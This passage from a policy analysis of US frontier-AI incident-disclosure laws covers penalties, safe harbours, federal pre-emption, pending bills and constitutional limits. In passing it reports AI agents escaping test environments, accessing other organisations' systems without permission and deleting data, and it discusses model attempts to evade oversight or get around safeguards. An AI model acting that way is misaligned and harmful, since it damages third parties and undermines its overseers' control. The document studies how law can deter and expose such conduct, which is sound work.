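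By September, the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches that year. The newest complaint, described in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, concerned a framework OpenAI had adopted in May. The framework provides for every new model to receive a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project could find no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it still managed its most serious risks through an older framework, which it had used to assess both models.

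Only an auditor or an official with access to OpenAI's records could settle this allegation, though it looks easier to test because OpenAI either assigned the levels or did not. An outsider can establish only that the levels are missing from the published documents, and OpenAI could have assigned them internally.

California's lawsuit of November 16 takes a different legal route. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, it makes two claims:

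- **Unfair competition:** OpenAI allegedly made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.
- **Public nuisance:** OpenAI's testing allegedly endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and this potential harm outweighed the social value of unsafe testing.

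The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend mainly on how a court counted violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. If it counted one violation by each defendant for every customer who had read a misleading statement, and there were 100,000 such customers, they would owe $500 million in total.

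The state's other requests could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. It wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on either claim.

Consumer-protection and nuisance laws can fill some of the gaps in a disclosure law, since they apply to companies of any size and do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. But they are a poor replacement for a disclosure law, because they are much harder to use against a company that says very little about its safety than against one that makes misleading promises about it.

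### Withholding access instead of fining

A government can also withhold something a company wants until the company files. Housing developers almost always submit their final cost certification because they cannot get their tax credit without it. The government does not have to detect the missing document or prove anything in court, and the penalty grows automatically with every day of delay.

For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent would be to forbid the release of a model until its report is complete. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a one-week delay would cost its developer $70 million, or 70 times California's maximum fine. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the specified penalty for ignoring that ban is the $1,000 daily charge, so the ban will work more like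 a small fee unless a court also orders the company to stop.

Government purchasing is a milder form of pressure. In March 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to explore stronger standards for AI companies that want government contracts (California Governor's Office, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). Such standards could require full deployment records for the systems the state buys, but they would have little effect on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

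Blocking access works best when a required document is plainly missing. It is less suitable for a disputed incident report, because thousands of businesses may depend on the model and would suffer during the dispute. A regulator may also hesitate to use such a severe measure, and companies will notice if it never does. A ban on release cannot stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally.

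California's panel would let state officials order an immediate shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court. Reserving this most severe measure for emergencies is sensible, because a late disclosure does not show that a model is dangerous. For ordinary disclosure failures, it would be more proportionate to delay a release when documents are missing and to fine the developer based on its revenue when they are false.

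### Where a safe harbour should end

A company that reports an incident also supplies evidence against itself. California's complaint, for example, relies partly on facts that OpenAI disclosed. The state was entitled to use these facts, but other developers may decide to publish less.

Suppose a future law fined a company $5 million for an escape caused by poor security, plus $1 million for hiding it, and that the state discovered one in five concealed escapes. A company that reported an escape would pay $5 million, while one that hid it would expect to pay $1.2 million (20 per cent of $6 million) and so would have a strong reason to conceal it. If a safe harbour cancelled the $5 million fine for companies that reported, they would pay nothing.

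Full immunity may not be necessary. A discount of more than 76 per cent would make reporting cheaper than concealment, because the remaining penalty would be below $1.2 million. A 90 per cent discount would leave $500,000 to pay and preserve some incentive to prevent the escape. Better detection would allow a smaller discount. If the state found half of all concealed escapes, a company that kept quiet would expect to pay $3 million, so a discount of just over 40 per cent would be enough.

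The 2025 version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer was not liable for harm from a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Under the final law, which protects developers much less, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This was an improvement, because a developer can pass an audit and remove a safeguard a month later. A court can still give a careful company credit for the audit.

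A safe harbour for incident reports should similarly protect a specific act, which is telling the regulator promptly and truthfully. It should cover near misses in full, since nobody has suffered a loss and the information may prevent one. It should not cover:

- an incident that the company caused by deliberately breaking a safety rule, an exclusion that also applies to pilots who report to NASA
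- a report that was late without good reason, or that left out important facts the company knew
- a repeat of the same fault after the company failed to make a promised repair.

The regulator should also be able to order repairs after any report, even if the company is immune from a fine, because the fault still needs fixing. It should still be able to use evidence it finds elsewhere, or a company could protect itself by reporting everything the day before an inspection.

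The protection should apply only to government penalties. If an agent deletes a supplier's customer database, the supplier loses the same amount whether the developer reports the deletion promptly or hides it, and should be able to recover that loss either way.

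## Who has the authority to require disclosure, and where does the law limit it?

Congress could require frontier developers throughout the United States to disclose information, and could stop the states from adding their own rules. By early December 2026 it had done neither, so the state laws stand. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). A federal agency can also override state law, but only with powers Congress has given it, and a president cannot do so by order alone.

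Even without a federal law, a state may not favour its own businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. This limit is unlikely to help AI developers much. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

### Executive Order 14365

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. President Trump then tried to restrain the states through Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models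 that would override state rules.

The FCC probably lacks the power to impose a disclosure requirement on AI developers, because a company can train an AI model without providing any telecommunications service. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia made a similar argument in a separate FCC inquiry, as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports. The agency can remove state barriers to building telecommunications networks, but they argued that this power does not let the agency override state oversight of "decisions made by software".

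Almost a year later, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were the order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None is a statute or sets a disclosure standard. The FTC's proposal concerns laws that affect what AI systems tell people, such as Colorado's former ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado rewrote that law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, called the FTC proposal "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption" in Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

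White House pressure can be enough to stop a state bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state Senate's majority leader on February 12 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. But the governor of Illinois signed that state's frontier AI law five months later.

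The administration has since moved towards overseeing developers itself. A June 2 order set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December, a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The government may learn a great deal this way, but a later president can end such a programme as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's reporting order.

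### California's clause for an equivalent federal rule

SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal rule can meet California's reporting requirement by complying with it, but violates California law if it doesn't. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions for designation.

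The clause would save developers from filing twice, but California might learn less, because the federal rule need not require developers to send reports to the state. The clause would also make a federal guideline that is voluntary everywhere else binding on any developer that chose to comply in California by following that guideline.

The clause covers only incident reporting, so California would still require a developer's safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. Congress has not yet passed an AI incident law that the state could designate.

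### The federal bills

Three bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would require incident reports. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. On the same day, Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes.

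| Bill | What a developer would report | First report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights, some near misses | 7 days, to the Commerce Department | $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The state laws' four categories, without the injury requirement | 72 hours, to the Commerce Department | $1 million a day for each violation |
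| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing | 15 days, to the Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

The first two bills would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but the Kill Switch Act probably would not have, because the attack began inside a test.

Daily penalties would also make concealment riskier. At the maximum rate, it would take 40 days under Moran's bill and 80 days under the FRONTIER Act for penalties to reach the $80 million that made reporting the cheaper choice in the earlier example.

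Moran's bill has the widest trigger. Developers would have to report a model's ability to help people make biological weapons, for example, even if nobody had used it. They would also have to report any model behaviour that amounts to an attempt to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain access without permission. Since a blocked attempt is still an attempt, a developer might have to file a detailed report on events for which the three-tier rule proposed earlier would require only a quarterly count.

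The Commerce Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm within 48 hours, and about supplemental reports within 30 days. Read literally, the text doesn't require the Secretary to tell them about an ordinary first report, which looks like a drafting mistake.

The same bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments also could not use the information to regulate or penalise that developer, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself. The ban on using reports as evidence goes too far because it also covers private lawsuits. A business harmed by an AI agent could still sue, but it would have to prove its case from other evidence.

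The FRONTIER Act borrows more from the states. Large developers would file quarterly summaries of internal risk, hire an auditor every year and register their owners, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of registered developers. The bill improves on the state laws in two ways. Its definition of a large developer would require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, which would cover a start-up that spends heavily before it earns much. The department would also receive the full version of any published report that a developer redacts.

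In exchange, the July bill would pre-empt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But on November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. She had not released its full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

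Two newer proposals rely less on developers' reports. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws.

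None of these bills is law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control Congress.

### One national rule or state experiments

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that the association assumes would come from faster adoption of AI.

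It also covers state AI laws of every kind. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That argument fits chatbot or age-verification laws better than the three frontier laws, which apply to only a handful of companies and are similar enough for one framework to satisfy them all.

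A stronger argument for a national rule is that a model that escapes in California can attack a company in Ohio, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he also defends the states as "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act supports his point, since its 72-hour deadline and ownership register were in state laws first.

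States' authority to require disclosure depends on whether federal law sets a minimum or a maximum. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act's safety rules would have suspended some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". A maximum would be especially harmful if the federal definition of an incident had a gap like California's, because no state could close it.

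Under a federal minimum, it can be hard to decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours but only when someone was injured, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and also covered incidents without injuries. The state law would be stricter on timing but cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring courts to compare each provision separately, so that the shorter deadline and the wider definition would both apply.

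### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply different tests depending on what a law makes a company disclose.

| Required statement | Test | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product or service | The duty must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome | The date on which a model left its test environment |
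| Other commercial speech | The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary | A prescribed warning in an advertisement, if its wording is disputed |
| Opinions, or statements on contested public questions | The law must be the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest | Whether a model's political answers are harmful |

The easiest legal test for a government to pass when it requires disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. The Court limited the test in 2018, when it ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions.

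California has since lost important cases over reports to the state. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the state probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, and in 2025 California agreed not to enforce those provisions. The same court ruled against requiring online services to assess whether they exposed children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. A reporting requirement can therefore still raise constitutional problems when the reports go only to a regulator.

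In November 2025 the appeals court temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but declined to block another that requires them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court gave no reasons, but its decisions fit a distinction between reporting measurements and giving opinions, which may be where the law limits mandatory disclosure.

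AI developers have begun to make similar arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued to stop AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

None of these cases concerned SB 53. The incident reports it requires look fairly safe from legal challenge, because they mostly contain facts about a company's own model. Its risk assessments are easier to challenge, because they require judgement and a model's dangerous output may consist of words. The state's best defence is that developers choose their own methods and thresholds, and that help with a biological weapon is a physical danger rather than an unpopular opinion. Requiring developers to record a deployment's permissions, hours of use and dates would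 be easier to defend than requiring them to state whether a model is "safe".

The First Amendment also restrains the federal government. Opponents say the FTC's proposal on ideological bias in AI is unconstitutional speech regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026).

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it. It can count as property, so a government that publishes one may have to pay for it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets in such data. The Supreme Court held that publishing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a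 "taking" that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, because it knew the agency might disclose the data and accepted that in return for permission to sell its products.

An AI law is therefore legally safer if it states in advance what officials will publish, but advance notice may not be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. The court reasoned that letting the companies keep selling a lawful product did not justify destroying their valuable secrets.

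Confidential filing avoids most of this risk, and federal officials who leak trade secrets without authority can go to prison. Trade-secret law is also a weak reason to hide an incident. A developer's training method may be worth billions to its rivals, but disclosing that its model broke into a supplier's database would only embarrass the developer.

### One incident, three reports

Suppose Larch AI, the fictional developer from the earlier example, sells a frontier model in California, New York and the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In March 2027 it learns that thieves have copied the model's weights. Nearly three weeks later it learns that they used the model to tamper with a French patient's insulin pump, and that the patient is in hospital.

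| Date | What Larch learns | California | New York | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Thieves copied the weights | Nothing due | Nothing due | First report by March 6 |
| March 20 | The theft led to an injury | Report by April 4 | Report by March 23 | If Larch first reported on March 6, an update by April 3 |

If the thieves could strike again soon, both state laws would also require Larch to warn an appropriate authority by March 21. Larch would have to work out whether that meant the FBI, the French police or both.

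Larch could report most of the facts on a shared form. It would enter the model version, dates, harm and deployment record number once, then send updates to every regulator. A common incident number would also stop officials from counting one theft as three. The OECD's format already includes many of the fields.

The form could not determine whether or when a report was due. Each law sets a different legal test, so Larch would need a separate page for each regulator explaining why the event qualified. The form also could not give the reports the same legal protection. If Moran's bill became law, the report to the Commerce Department could not be used in court against Larch, but its reports to California and the EU would not automatically have that protection.

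If Larch tried to simplify matters by sending everyone the full European report on March 6, the report could become public in California. SB 53 exempts only reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, and the theft would not yet count as one. Larch would have to rely on more general exemptions to keep its report private, so its lawyers might well advise it to wait. California could fix this by extending SB 53's exemption to reports that developers file early or voluntarily.
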